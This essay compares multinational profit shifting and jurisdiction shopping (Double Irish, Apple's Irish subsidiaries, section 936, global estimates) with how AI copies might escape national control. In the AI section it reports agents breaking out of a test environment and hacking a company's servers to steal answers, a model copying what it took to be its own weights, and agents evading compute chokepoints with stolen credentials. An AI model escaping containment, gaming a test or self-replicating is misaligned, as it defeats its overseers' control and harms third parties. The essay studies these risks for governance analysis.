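# Multinational firms' jurisdiction shopping and whether AI copies could escape national control in the same way

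## What is jurisdiction shopping, and why compare firms with AI copies?

Jurisdiction shopping means placing an activity, an asset or a legal home in whichever country has the most favourable rules. For example, a Greek shipowner might register a tanker in Liberia, or a Californian technology company might assign its trademarks to a subsidiary in Ireland. Most of this is lawful, and it usually involves a haven state, which gains by offering foreigners lighter rules, lower taxes or more secrecy than they face at home. Multinational firms book hundreds of billions of dollars of profit a year in such states, where they have few staff and little equipment.

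In recent years several writers have asked whether artificial intelligence could escape national control in the same way. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run it in any country. If firms with factories and employees could play states off against each other, software that has neither might do so more easily.

### How states claim authority

A state's jurisdiction is its legal authority over a person, firm, asset or act, or the territory where that authority holds. The most familiar ground for jurisdiction is territory: a state may make law for persons, property and conduct within its borders. This rule comes from the *Restatement (Fourth)* of foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers and judges, and is reproduced in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a page in a free online casebook. Under another rule on the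 same page, conduct abroad can fall under a state's law if it has "a substantial effect within its territory", so companies that fix prices at a meeting in Geneva may break US law if American buyers end up paying more. A state may also regulate what its own nationals do abroad, under the section reproduced in H2O's *United States v. Walczak*, and companies have a nationality too.

These claims overlap. Suppose a US company runs a data centre in Brazil for customers in Germany. Brazil has a claim over the building, the United States over the company, and Germany over services that reach its residents. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of data centres outside the United States, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) call the operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", a legal ground for a government to claim authority over something otherwise beyond its reach. They also warn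 that a claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. A state may make rules for conduct abroad, but its police cannot normally enter a foreign data centre without the host country's consent.

The European Union's AI Act bases its jurisdiction partly on effects. It covers some AI providers outside the Union and requires them to appoint a representative inside it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that some scholars read these provisions as an attempt to stop developers from escaping the Act by relocating, but argues that ways around the Act remain.

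### One business, many companies

Apple is legally a Californian parent company and a network of separate companies it controls. *Voice, Exit… Arbitrage* (Palan, 2024) describes most multinationals this way. The parent holds a majority of a subsidiary's shares, which lets it choose the board. The board appoints the managers, and the subsidiary can set up subsidiaries of its own. Dozens or hundreds of companies then act on one plan, although each is a distinct legal person with its own home country, contracts and debts.

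Firms first used foreign subsidiaries to solve ordinary business problems. Nineteenth-century American manufacturers worked abroad through agents, who sometimes defected to competitors, or through branches, whose debts the parent was liable for. Near the end of the century, New Jersey allowed one corporation to own shares in another, hoping to attract business from New York, and other US states copied it. Manufacturers could then own foreign subsidiaries that held local patents, raised money locally and had the legal protection of a domestic company.

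It also let the group choose a country for each function. The company that owns the patents can be tax resident (taxed as a local) in a country that taxes royalties lightly. The company that lends to the rest of the group can be based in a financial centre, and the factories can stay close to workers and ports. Adolf Berle, a lawyer who advised the Roosevelt administration, saw that regulators inside the United States in effect reached "merely a fragment" of the business, because each state governed only the company it had chartered. Palan extends this point worldwide. Tax officials know that a group acts as one, but they can directly regulate only the companies in their own territory.

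Political scientists usually say that firms put pressure on governments in two ways, by lobbying or by leaving. Palan adds a third, in which a firm stays where it is but sets up a subsidiary in a jurisdiction with more favorable laws and uses it for transactions that its home government would not welcome.

### Avoidance, evasion and arbitrage

Tax avoidance is legal. Palan describes two Apple subsidiaries, registered in Ireland, that reported income of $30 billion and $74 billion between 2009 and 2012. They were tax resident in neither Ireland nor the United States, because Irish law based residence on where a company was managed and US law on where it was registered. The EU's highest court decided in September 2024 that Ireland had given Apple unlawful state aid, but that decision was about Ireland's tax rulings, and Apple had not hidden its income.

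Evasion breaks the law, typically by concealing who owns or earns what. In *Offshore*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, the security scholar Brian Nussbaum (2023) describes an oligarch who has looted a Russian mining company and owns a yacht and a Miami apartment through a trust in Liechtenstein, a shell company in Jersey and further shells in the Cayman Islands. A shell company exists on paper and has no real business. The length of the chain protects the oligarch because an investigator must get past a different country's secrecy rules at each link.

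Regulatory arbitrage means exploiting a difference between two sets of rules, whether on tax or another subject. Shipowners do it when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia, under "flags of convenience", to escape stricter safety and labour rules at home while running the ships from elsewhere. Regulatory arbitrage overlaps with avoidance when it is lawful and with evasion when it relies on deception.

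### Operated and uncontrolled copies

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights. An AI copy is one running instance of the model, and a provider can run thousands from the same weights. Large models run efficiently only on accelerators, which are specialised chips such as GPUs. Cloud companies rent these out from cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres in one place. A customer with accounts in Frankfurt and Singapore can start copies in one city and shut down copies in the other. Copying the weights to a new country also leaves the original in place, so the model can be in both countries at once.

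Who is responsible for an AI copy matters as much as where it runs. Operated copies have an identifiable company or person who is legally responsible for them, while uncontrolled copies run without anyone able to direct or stop them. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, by the economist Tyler Cowen and his co-author Pearson, describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. The agents had escaped the test environment, but they were still operated copies because Hugging Face would have known to sue OpenAI.

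Their term "untethered" covers any agent whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or institution. It is broader than "uncontrolled" because it includes agents run by a shell company or by someone in North Korea. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), likewise sorts agents by whether the law can find a developer or deployer: one firm fills both roles, two known parties share them, or nobody identifiable fills either. A hidden operator can still switch the agent off, and can be frightened, bribed or arrested. This is evasion by a person, as with the oligarch's yacht, and a new problem arises only when no person can stop a copy.

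Whether such copies can survive today is uncertain. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents able to cover their own costs are a near-term possibility, but acknowledges that agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, although in at least one laboratory study a model copied what it took to be its own weights to new servers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) found only two eligible studies of autonomous replication. The results conflicted, and the reviewers rated the evidence "speculative". That rating is a poor guide to what current models can do, because the review covers systems available up to mid-2025 and models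 have improved a great deal since.

### The comparison with offshore finance

Nussbaum makes the comparison most directly. He imagines a firm that wants to swing a neighbouring country's election with machine-written misinformation, which is illegal in its home country. The firm puts each function in a separate country, as a multinational would. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey.

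He thinks AI and finance are alike in ways that matter for enforcement. Both move at electronic speed, their assets are hard to find or seize across borders, and investigators need help from several governments at once. He argues that ships strengthen his case because their owners manage to choose their regulators even though ships are huge and easy to track. He takes his remedies from the fight against money laundering. Governments would make large technology companies police their customers, as banks already must, and would set up joint task forces. Journalists and whistleblowers would expose much of what these measures missed. He admits that this "may not work very well".

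Nussbaum argues by analogy and presents no measurements. In 2023 he could cite patchy rules and OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy, but not an offshore AI industry. Every system in his example has an owner who hopes to profit, so the owner moves liability offshore. His argument is about copies that someone operates, though the operator is sometimes hidden.

Others have approached the subject from regulation and corporate law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments must choose between writing their own rules, which lets companies exploit the differences, and harmonising them, which requires reconciling conflicting interests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) raises the possibility that AI companies will stay where they are but move their workloads to countries with lower standards, which is close to Palan's third option. Inference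 Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* starts with the companies that have left Delaware for Texas or Nevada. It argues that managers, shareholders and customers still tie firms to places, but that AI will loosen those ties because a growing share of labour will be able to "hop between datacentres".

Writers tend to compare AI copies that have no operator to ships with a hidden owner or no flag. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay its server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The paper compares it to a vessel whose owner hides behind foreign shell companies. Courts deal with that by arresting the ship itself and selling it to pay the claim. Rajagopalan, whom Cowen and Pearson quote, would treat an unregistered agent as a "stateless vessel" that every law-abiding provider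 may refuse to serve. A flag of convenience protects a ship's owner because the flag state, such as Panama, has rights of its own. A ship without a flag has less protection because it has no state to object when another country's navy boards it.

### The argument in premises

The worry that runs through these writings comes down to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. States act within territories.
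2. Mobile actors settle where the rules are weakest.
3. AI copies are more mobile than firms.
4. So states will control AI copies less well than they control firms.

People made much the same argument about the internet in the 1990s. Michael Froomkin, in *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, predicted that offshore "data havens" would weaken privacy and securities law, though he thought the threat to income tax "vastly overstated". By 2009, in *Regulatory Arbitrage Lives*, he had begun to doubt some of his assumptions as governments adapted. Jack Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy* had already argued that sceptics of regulation wrongly assumed a state's authority stops at its borders. This history shows what evidence would help test the premise about territory. Cases where a government had a sound legal claim but still could not reach the company, the servers or the records would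 support it. The premise would be weaker if governments have regularly changed conduct abroad by pressuring people, banks or suppliers within their reach.

What companies do is better evidence of where mobile actors settle than what they say. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards countries with little oversight, but a company that wants lighter rules has an obvious reason to say this, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the warning with suspicion. Some countries do compete to attract technology companies. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* praises El Salvador for charging them no tax on income or capital gains. The premise that firms move to places with lighter rules would be supported if relocations followed rule changes and increased with the gap between countries. Firms that accept strict rules to keep customers,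 investors or skilled staff would count against it. Before applying the premise to uncontrolled copies, we would need to know whether a copy with no owner would choose a location by its laws at all, or would run wherever it could get chips.

The mobility of AI copies can be measured by how long it takes to move a large model's weights, what the move costs, and whether enough accelerators are idle at the destination. Quick, cheap and unnoticed moves would support the premise that copies are mobile, while scarce chips would undercut it. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* argues that the leading developers are "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", which ties them to the places where the largest clusters are coming online. An uncontrolled copy would also have to find and pay for its machines without a company's credit or contracts, so evidence about copies that companies operate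 cannot settle how mobile an uncontrolled one would be.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that states can control firms mainly because firms find it hard to move. The main reason may instead be that firms have directors to prosecute, assets to seize and sales to lose. A company that operates a copy has all of these wherever the copy runs. An uncontrolled copy has no directors and perhaps no sales, and it would be just as hard to punish if it never left its first data centre. The law might then have to act through whoever sells it computing power or moves its money, as Broughel argues in *operation chokepoint for ai agents*, though agents using private hardware or stolen credentials could still get past those sellers.

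## How do firms shift profits abroad, and how much escapes tax?

Profit shifting means moving reported profit from a group's companies in high-tax countries to its companies in low-tax countries in order to reduce tax. When a French subsidiary pays its Irish sister company €1 million for a service, taxable profit falls by that amount in France and rises by the same amount in Ireland. The group's total profit is unchanged, but it owes less tax, and no employee or machine has to move. Gidron, Wier and Zucman (2026), in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, estimate that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion of profit to tax havens in 2023.

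### Prices, loans and intangible assets

A group can move profit by adjusting a transfer price, which is what one of its companies charges another. Suppose a German factory spends €800 making a machine and sells it to the group's Swiss trading company, which resells it to customers for €1,000. At a transfer price of €950, Germany can tax €150 of profit and Switzerland €50. At €820, Germany can tax only €20 and Switzerland the other €180. A group can also do this with imports, by having the company in the high-tax country overpay, and with services such as management and advertising.

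Loans within the group move profit because interest is usually a deductible cost. If a Luxembourg affiliate lends the German factory €100 million at 8%, €8 million of profit moves from Germany to Luxembourg every year. The group could instead fund the factory by buying new shares in it, but dividends are not normally deductible.

The remaining channel is moving intangible assets, such as patents, trademarks and algorithms, which have no physical location. The group transfers ownership of the asset to an affiliate in a low-tax jurisdiction, and every other company in the group that uses the asset then pays that affiliate a royalty. The engineers who created the asset stay where they were.

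Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) found in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that interest plays a minor role in profit shifting worldwide. To trace shifted profits, they followed payments for intellectual property, head-office services, information technology, and finance and insurance. They left out trade in goods because earlier research suggests that it matters less than other channels. They also found unusually high profits in tax havens across industries, not only in technology. They suggest this may be because any firm can create a logo, place it in a low-tax country and charge its other companies for using it.

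### The arm's-length principle

The main legal defence against profit shifting is the arm's-length principle, which requires companies in a group to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. A tax inspector can look up the market price of copper or wheat, and can look for machines similar to the German one that independent firms have sold.

A unique patent has no such price, because its owner would rarely sell it to a competitor and there are few comparable sales. Its value also depends on products that may not exist yet, and the group knows more about those than the inspector does. Tørsløv and colleagues point out that sometimes nobody can say where the group created the asset, because subsidiaries in several countries worked on it together.

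Part of the problem is that tax offices have too few staff to check every transaction. More inspectors would help with pricing machines and loans, but they could not establish the market price of an algorithm that has never been offered for sale. Gidron and colleagues cite studies in which tougher enforcement of transfer prices mainly created more work for tax professionals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that writes international tax guidance, has acknowledged "increasing doubts" about relying on the principle. The weights of a leading AI model would be hard to price for the same reason, and a developer could assign them to a foreign affiliate without moving the computers that run the model.

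### A worked example

Suppose a company makes a profit of $200 million a year from a patented drug in a country with a 25% tax rate, so it pays $50 million in tax. It sells the patent to its own affiliate in a country with a 5% rate, then pays the affiliate $150 million a year for the right to keep making the drug.

| Each year | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the high-tax country | $200 million | $50 million |
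| Tax there at 25% | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| Profit in the low-tax country | $0 | $150 million |
| Tax there at 5% | $0 | $7.5 million |
| Total profit | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total tax | $50 million | $20 million |

The group saves $30 million a year, but it must pay tax on the sale of the patent, so its gain depends on the sale price. Suppose the patent has ten years left and the group discounts future money at 10% a year. The royalties are then worth about $920 million today, and the tax savings about $184 million. At an honest price of $920 million, the group would owe $230 million in tax on the sale, which is more than the scheme saves. If it persuades the tax office that the patent is worth only $300 million, it owes $75 million and gains about $109 million overall.

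More generally, if *V* is the present value of the royalties, the sale pays whenever the price is below

*V* × (1 − low tax rate ÷ high tax rate),

which here is 80% of $920 million, or about $737 million. (The calculation treats the whole sale price as taxable gain and assumes that the affiliate cannot deduct what it paid.) A group therefore does best to sell early, before a drug has passed its trials or a program has found customers, when nobody can prove that a low price is wrong.

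### The Double Irish

The Double Irish combined royalties of this kind with a mismatch between Irish and American law. A US group registered two companies in Ireland. The first sold the group's products outside the United States. The second held the intangible assets and charged the first royalties for using them, according to an account by International Monetary Fund (IMF) researchers that the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, reproduces. The directors ran the second company from somewhere like Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, so the company was not a tax resident of Ireland under Irish law.

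The selling company paid nearly all its income in royalties, according to Fortune (2014). If it earned €100 million after its other costs and paid €95 million in royalties, Ireland could tax only the remaining €5 million. At the Irish rate of 12.5%, the tax would be €625,000.

The group also faced US tax. Until 2017 the United States taxed the foreign profits of its companies at the domestic rate, but a company could usually defer the tax by leaving the money in a foreign subsidiary. Anti-haven rules limited deferral for passive income, such as royalties that one foreign subsidiary received from another. The Treasury's 1997 "check-the-box" rules gave groups a way around this limit by letting them treat the selling company as a branch of the company that owned the assets. For US tax purposes there was then only one Irish company, and since a company cannot pay royalties to itself, there were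 no royalties to which the anti-haven rules could apply. Christian Aid's *'Impossible' structures* (2017) singles out the Double Irish because it carried royalties through Ireland to tax havens and also defeated the US rules.

Some groups added a Dutch company between the two Irish ones to avoid withholding tax, which a country deducts from payments as they leave. Boller, Luo and Sun (2024) mention this variant, the "Dutch Sandwich", in *The End of the Double Irish*. To gauge how common the main structure was, they counted US multinationals that disclosed at least two Irish subsidiaries. By 2020 these firms accounted for more than 60% of the assets and pre-tax income of all US multinationals in their data. This is at best a rough upper limit, because a firm can have two Irish subsidiaries for other reasons.

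Ireland ended the arrangement under international pressure. In October 2014 the government announced that companies incorporated in Ireland would also have to be tax resident there, as FM Magazine's *Ireland plans to eliminate corporate tax loophole* reported. The rule took effect for new companies in January 2015, and existing ones had until the end of 2020. In *Opening Statement* (2022), the economist Seamus Coffey used payments data to trace the result. He found that most royalties leaving Ireland had gone to offshore centres such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, but royalties to the United States then rose from an average of €8 billion a year to €53 billion in 2020 and €90 billion in 2021.

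Those flows help show whose tax the structure avoided. Coffey argues in *No fallout from the demise of the 'double-Irish'* that when Google and Facebook dropped the Double Irish, nothing changed in Ireland or in the countries where their customers lived. The Irish selling company still paid large royalties for technology developed elsewhere, but it now paid them to the United States. On this view, the Double Irish mainly postponed or avoided American tax. A critic could reply that the customers' countries collected little both before and after, which is an objection to the royalty itself rather than to where it went.

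### Apple's Irish companies

Apple's arrangement is unusually well documented because it ended in court. Two subsidiaries, Apple Sales International and Apple Operations Europe, were tax resident in neither Ireland nor the United States. They held licences to use Apple's intellectual property and earned the profits on its sales outside the United States. Both had branches in Ireland, but because they were not Irish residents, Ireland could tax only the profits that belonged to those branches.

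The dispute was therefore about how to divide each company's profit between its Irish branch and its head office outside Ireland. The Irish tax authority approved Apple's method in rulings in 1991 and 2007. That method assigned the profits from the licences to the head offices, which put them outside Irish tax. The European Commission later described these head offices as existing only on paper. According to Euronews (2024), the Commission calculated that Apple paid tax rates as low as 0.005%, or €50 on each €1 million of profit.

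EU law forbids member states to give selected firms advantages that distort competition. In 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings had given Apple such an advantage from 1991 to 2014, and ordered Ireland to recover about €13 billion. Ireland and Apple appealed. The EU's General Court sided with them in 2020, holding that the Commission had not proved a selective advantage, but the Court of Justice overturned that decision on 10 September 2024.

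The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-465/20 P* (2024) summarizes the higher court's reasoning. The court held that Irish law required comparing each subsidiary's Irish branch with that subsidiary's own head office. On that comparison, the profits from the licences belonged to the Irish branches. A comparison with Apple's headquarters in California, where Apple designed its products, would have made the branches look unimportant and deserving of little profit. The decision did not make it unlawful in general for a company to be resident nowhere.

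*Winding up of the Ireland Apple escrow fund*, a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, records that Apple had already paid €13.1 billion in tax and €1.2 billion in interest in 2018, into an escrow account that neither side could draw on alone. Apple later withdrew €455 million because other countries were taxing some of the same profits. After the judgment, the Irish tax authority issued bills for €12.7 billion, covering 2003 to 2014, and the fund closed in May 2025. The Irish government had argued in court for most of a decade against receiving more than €13 billion. A haven state may value its reputation with investors more than the tax from even a very large company.

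Apple consistently denied avoiding any tax it owed. In 2013 it told a US Senate subcommittee that it complied with "both the laws and spirit of the laws", in testimony published by Tax Notes as *Apple Calls for Legislation to Simplify Corporate Tax System*. CNN (2024) reported that after the 2024 judgment a spokesperson said "there has never been a special deal", and the company pointed to more than $20 billion it had paid in US tax.

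### Estimating the total

Public company accounts miss most of the profit, so adding up such cases would not give a global figure. Tørsløv and colleagues used Orbis, a large commercial database of company accounts, and could trace only 17% of multinationals' global profits for 2012 to particular subsidiaries. Apple made €55.3 billion in profit worldwide in 2016, but its subsidiaries in Orbis accounted for €2.0 billion of it. Many havens have no public register of company accounts, or have one that does not show income.

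They instead used figures that national statistics offices compile from confidential surveys. These cover the wages and profits of all foreign-owned firms in a country, usually defined as firms in which foreigners hold more than half the voting shares. The researchers compared how much profit foreign-owned and local firms make per dollar of wages. Gidron and colleagues have extended the method to 2023.

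In most countries the two kinds of firm look alike. Local firms make 30 to 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, and foreign-owned firms slightly less. In Ireland in 2015, however, local firms made about 50 cents while foreign-owned firms made $8. The method treats the gap as shifted profit:

shifted profit = (foreign firms' profit per dollar of wages − local firms' profit per dollar of wages) × foreign firms' wages.

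The researchers therefore estimate that foreign-owned firms in Ireland booked $7.50 of shifted profit for each dollar of wages they paid, or about 94% of their total profit there. They add up the results for some 40 havens to get the world total. To find out which countries lost the profit, they trace the unusually large royalties, fees and interest payments that flow into each haven.

The calculation rests on three assumptions:

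- Having more machinery and buildings per worker does not by itself change the ratio of profit to wages.
- Foreign-owned and local firms in a haven face the same degree of competition.
- Local firms' own profits are not swollen by profit shifting.

None of these assumptions holds exactly. The last probably makes the estimate too low, because a Swiss multinational counts as local in Switzerland and may also shift profit there. The assumption about competition could make it too high, since a firm like Google has more market power than a typical Irish company.

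A separate calculation from different data lends some support to the wage comparison's estimate of $616 billion. The unusually large payments into havens came to $649 billion in 2015.

### The results for 2023 and the rise since 1975

Gidron and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion in profits to tax havens in 2023. That was 34% of the profits that firms booked outside their headquarters country, and about 6% of all corporate profits, most of which firms earn at home. Governments lost $267 billion in tax as a result, equal to 7.6% of the corporate tax they collected worldwide and about 0.3% of world income.

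Ireland received the most shifted profit, $184 billion, followed by the Netherlands with $164 billion and Singapore with $132 billion. Germany lost the equivalent of 34% of its corporate tax revenue to profit shifting and the United Kingdom 23%, while the United States lost 7% and China 3%. American firms shifted 41% of their foreign profits, compared with 31% for other firms.

| Year | Share of foreign profits shifted to havens | Corporate tax revenue lost worldwide |
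|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4% | about 1% |
| 2000 | about 20% | 3.6% |
| 2010 | about 22% | 5.9% |
| 2015 | 36% | 8.4% |
| 2023 | 34% | 7.6% |

For most of this period, governments lost little revenue to profit shifting because few corporate profits were foreign. By 1998 firms were shifting 22% of their foreign profits, but governments were still losing less than 3% of corporate tax. Foreign profits then grew from about 4% of all corporate profits in 1992 to more than 17% in 2023. Gidron and colleagues link the early rise in shifting to the growth of a tax-avoidance industry in the 1980s and to the check-the-box rules. They suggest that the jump after 2010 may reflect the profits of large US technology companies, though they say this needs more research. The share of foreign profits that firms shift has fallen slightly since 2015.

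The older figures are much less certain. Long records exist only for US multinationals, so for years before 2015 the researchers effectively scaled up American data to the world, assuming that US firms always accounted for about half of all shifted profit. The note to one of their graphs gives about 2% for the late 1970s, which differs from the 4% for 1975, but the gap is small compared with the present level of 34%.

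Revisions to the estimates also show how uncertain they are. In *Global Profit Shifting, 1975–2019*, which used an earlier version of the series, Wier and Zucman estimated that the revenue loss rose from 9% to 10% between 2015 and 2019. The current version puts it at about 8.5% in both years. The revision for 2019 is larger than the whole change between 2015 and 2023, so small year-to-year changes deserve little weight.

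### Other estimates and the dispute over double counting

Before this series, global estimates of lost revenue ranged from $80 billion to $280 billion a year, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting*. The newer figure of $267 billion is near the top of that range, though it is for a later year, when profits were larger. Some studies that use other methods produce similar estimates. Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that $143 billion in profit was shifted out of the United States in 2015, and they cite an estimate by Guvenen and colleagues of about $162 billion.

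*International Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Beer, de Mooij and Liu, 2018), a review for the IMF, pooled many studies of how strongly reported profits respond to tax rates. It found that a tax rate one percentage point lower than elsewhere raises the pre-tax profit a company reports by about 1.5%. A gap of 20 points would then raise reported profit by about a third, far less than the sixteenfold difference between foreign and local firms in Ireland. This may be partly because many of the studies use databases like Orbis, which omit the most profitable haven subsidiaries. An average response across ordinary countries may also be a poor guide to places where the tax rate is close to zero.

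The most serious challenge to estimates of profit shifting came from two accounting professors, Blouin and Robinson (2020), who argued in *Double counting accounting* that researchers had overstated the problem by misunderstanding US statistics on foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a Bermuda company owns a Luxembourg company, which owns a German factory that earns $100 million. If each owner also reports its subsidiary's profit as income, the statistics will show $300 million, $200 million of it in tax havens, although the group has shifted no profit.

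Tørsløv and colleagues agree that one US measure, "net income", double-counts profit, but they do not use it. Their measure covers profit from a company's own production and leaves out income from owning other companies, so it would record the $100 million once, in Germany. This definition rules out double counting, but the criticism still applies to older estimates that relied on net income.

It is harder to be sure which country the profits belong to. Blouin and Robinson added this problem to the title of a later version of their paper, *Accounting for the Profits of Multinational Enterprises* (2019, revised 2024). US statistics show American firms earning more in Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands than those countries' own statistics do. Tørsløv and colleagues raise the havens' figures to match the American ones, partly because the American figures agree well with those of non-haven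 countries. Coffey argues that the US data have historically overstated profits in Ireland. If he is right and the money was really in Bermuda, Ireland's place at the top of the list would be in doubt. The world total would change much less, because both count as havens.

Large multinationals now report their profits and taxes to tax authorities country by country. The Tax Justice Network (2020), a campaign group, considers these reports more consistent than the older US data and mostly free of double counting. The reports still have a weakness, because companies had no instructions on how to treat dividends from their subsidiaries.

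### Tax competition or real activity?

The Tax Foundation objects to both the numbers and the word "haven". Several European countries tax income from patents and similar assets at a reduced rate, known as a "patent box". The think tank argues that these schemes probably explain much of the result for Ireland, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. It points out that European countries lost an average of 12.2% of their corporate tax revenue in the study's figures, but only 3% to havens outside the EU. It considers this ordinary tax competition between developed countries.

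Tørsløv and colleagues agree that most profit leaving high-tax EU countries goes first to other EU members. But they estimate that about half of it ends up outside the Union, in places such as Bermuda, so the first destination doesn't show where all the profit ends up. The two sides also disagree partly over terminology. Germany loses the revenue whether the profit goes to a lawful patent box in Dublin or a letterbox company in Bermuda, although the legal remedies may differ.

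A patent box can explain why a firm would want to book profit in a country, but it does not show that the firm earned the profit there. Tørsløv and colleagues tested whether foreign-owned firms in havens are unusually profitable because they are more productive, for example because they own expensive factories or laboratories. They found that extra machinery and buildings could account for no more than 10% of the unusual profitability, although Ireland does have large pharmaceutical and chip plants. Among US firms, accounting for differences in industry and research spending changed the result little. Only 8% of the research staff at US firms' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens in 2014, while Gidron and colleagues estimate that US firms shifted 46% of their foreign profits to havens in 2015.

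## Why do multinationals stay tied to large markets?

In 2023 foreign-owned firms reported $6.67 of profit for every dollar of wages in Ireland, $5.71 in Luxembourg and $14.75 in Puerto Rico, according to Gidron and colleagues. Multinationals have moved profits to these places without moving a matching number of jobs. Most of their employees, factories and customers are still in larger countries, whose governments can use that presence to make them obey.

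### How strongly profit and investment respond to tax

Economists often measure responses to tax with a semi-elasticity, which is the percentage change in a quantity such as profit when the tax rate changes by one percentage point. The IMF review by Beer, de Mooij and Liu put it at about 1.5 for reported profit. *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens* (Suárez Serrato, 2018) estimates 1.77 for investment and cites a review of earlier studies with a median of 2.9. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that investment responds to tax at least as strongly as reported profit does, which is hard to reconcile with the Irish figures.

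The two numbers differ partly because the profit estimate covers havens poorly, but also because they measure different things. Investment is what a firm spends on plant in a year, and most of its plant already exists. Suppose a company owns factories worth $1 billion and spends $100 million a year replacing and expanding them. If a tax rise makes it invest 10% less, it spends $10 million less that year, or 1% of the value of its factories. The same company can move most of a year's profit by signing a royalty contract. When US firms dropped the Double Irish, their royalties went to the United States instead of Bermuda, and the Irish offices carried on as before.

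The economist Joel Slemrod describes a hierarchy of responses to tax, in which firms change their accounts and financing before they change what they produce and where. On this view, factories and jobs stay where they are partly because moving profits is cheaper. If a government stops firms from moving profits, they may move factories and jobs instead.

### The repeal of section 936

The United States ran something close to a test of this in Puerto Rico, a US territory that American tax law treats as a foreign country. From 1921 American firms paid no US tax on income from affiliates there. In 1976 Congress replaced the exemption with a tax credit, section 936 of the tax code, which had almost the same effect. A drug company could deduct its research costs on the mainland while a Puerto Rican affiliate collected the royalties tax-free. The affiliate could send the money home at once without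 US tax, whereas firms owed US tax on profits they brought back from other havens. *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit* (Suárez Serrato, 2020) puts the credits for the year before the credit's repeal at $5 billion in 2017 dollars, more than the affiliates paid in wages on the island.

Congress voted in 1996 to phase out the credit over ten years. Suárez Serrato compared firms that had used it with similar firms that had not. The repeal raised the affected firms' effective tax rate by 4.65 to 6 percentage points. Relative to the other firms, they cut worldwide investment by 10% and employment on the US mainland by 6.7%, and the share of their investment made abroad rose by 12%.

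Closing a haven can reduce investment at home because the haven in effect subsidises investment in the high-tax country. Suppose a firm is considering a factory in Ohio, where its profits face a 35% tax. If it can shift half of the profit to Puerto Rico and pay nothing on that half, its effective tax rate is 17.5%. Without the haven, the rate goes back to 35%, and a factory that was barely worth building at 17.5% is no longer worth building.

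For every worker the firms laid off, nearly four more jobs disappeared in the same local area. Employment growth was 7.2 percentage points lower in heavily exposed places (the 75th percentile) than in lightly exposed ones (the 25th), and the gap was still there 15 years after the repeal.

These results compare firms with other firms and places with other places, so they do not measure the national job loss. Competitors that had never used the credit may have hired some of the workers. The study also leaves out employment in Puerto Rico, so it does not show how many factories left the haven. Even so, firms kept more than nine-tenths of their mainland jobs after losing a very generous tax break.

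It is less clear where the profits went. Garrett and Suárez Serrato searched the affected firms' regulatory filings for mentions of havens they had not named before and found an increase of only 2.8%, too small to distinguish from chance. Suárez Serrato concludes that firms cannot easily substitute one haven for another. But the measure is crude, because it would miss a firm that booked more profit in a haven it had already named. The repeal also did not stop companies from booking profits in Puerto Rico, where the ratio of profits to wages was exceptionally high in 2023, long after the credit ended.

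### What holds a firm in place

An anchor is something a firm needs and cannot easily take to another country. For many firms, the most important anchor is their customers. A German carmaker can assign its trademark to an Irish affiliate, but its German buyers still live in Germany, where the German government and the EU decide which cars they may buy. The larger the market, the stronger this anchor is. A company that dislikes Malta's rules can stop selling there at little cost, but few large companies could give up the United States or the European Union.

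Skilled staff are hard to move because families, homes and sometimes visas tie them to a place, and because they like to live near other potential employers. A Bermuda company with no employees can own a patent, but developing new inventions requires researchers. This helps explain why US multinationals kept so few of their foreign research staff in tax havens.

A factory also depends on nearby suppliers, such as toolmakers, hauliers and repair firms, and rebuilding that network elsewhere takes years. The job losses after the repeal of section 936 show how closely local businesses can depend on one another, although some of those jobs were at shops and building firms that lost customers when wages fell.

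Firms also need national courts. A patent is granted by one state and enforced by its courts. If a firm moves ownership of a German patent to an Irish affiliate, the royalties go to the affiliate, but it must still ask a German court to stop a German copycat. Firms also usually have to pursue unpaid bills and broken contracts where the other party has its assets.

Firms that need outside money are tied to large capital markets. To sell shares to the American public, a company must publish accounts and accept the authority of the US securities regulator. Garrett and Suárez Serrato could count mentions of havens only because listed companies had to file reports with that regulator. A firm that pays for its own growth can avoid some of this scrutiny.

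Finally, a state can seize what is inside its borders, including factories, stock in warehouses, bank balances and money that local customers owe. A mining company can lose a great deal this way, but a software company may own little more than some laptops in a country where it has millions of users. A government that wants to tax or regulate the software company therefore has to rely more on the company's customers.

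### Taxes and rules based on customers

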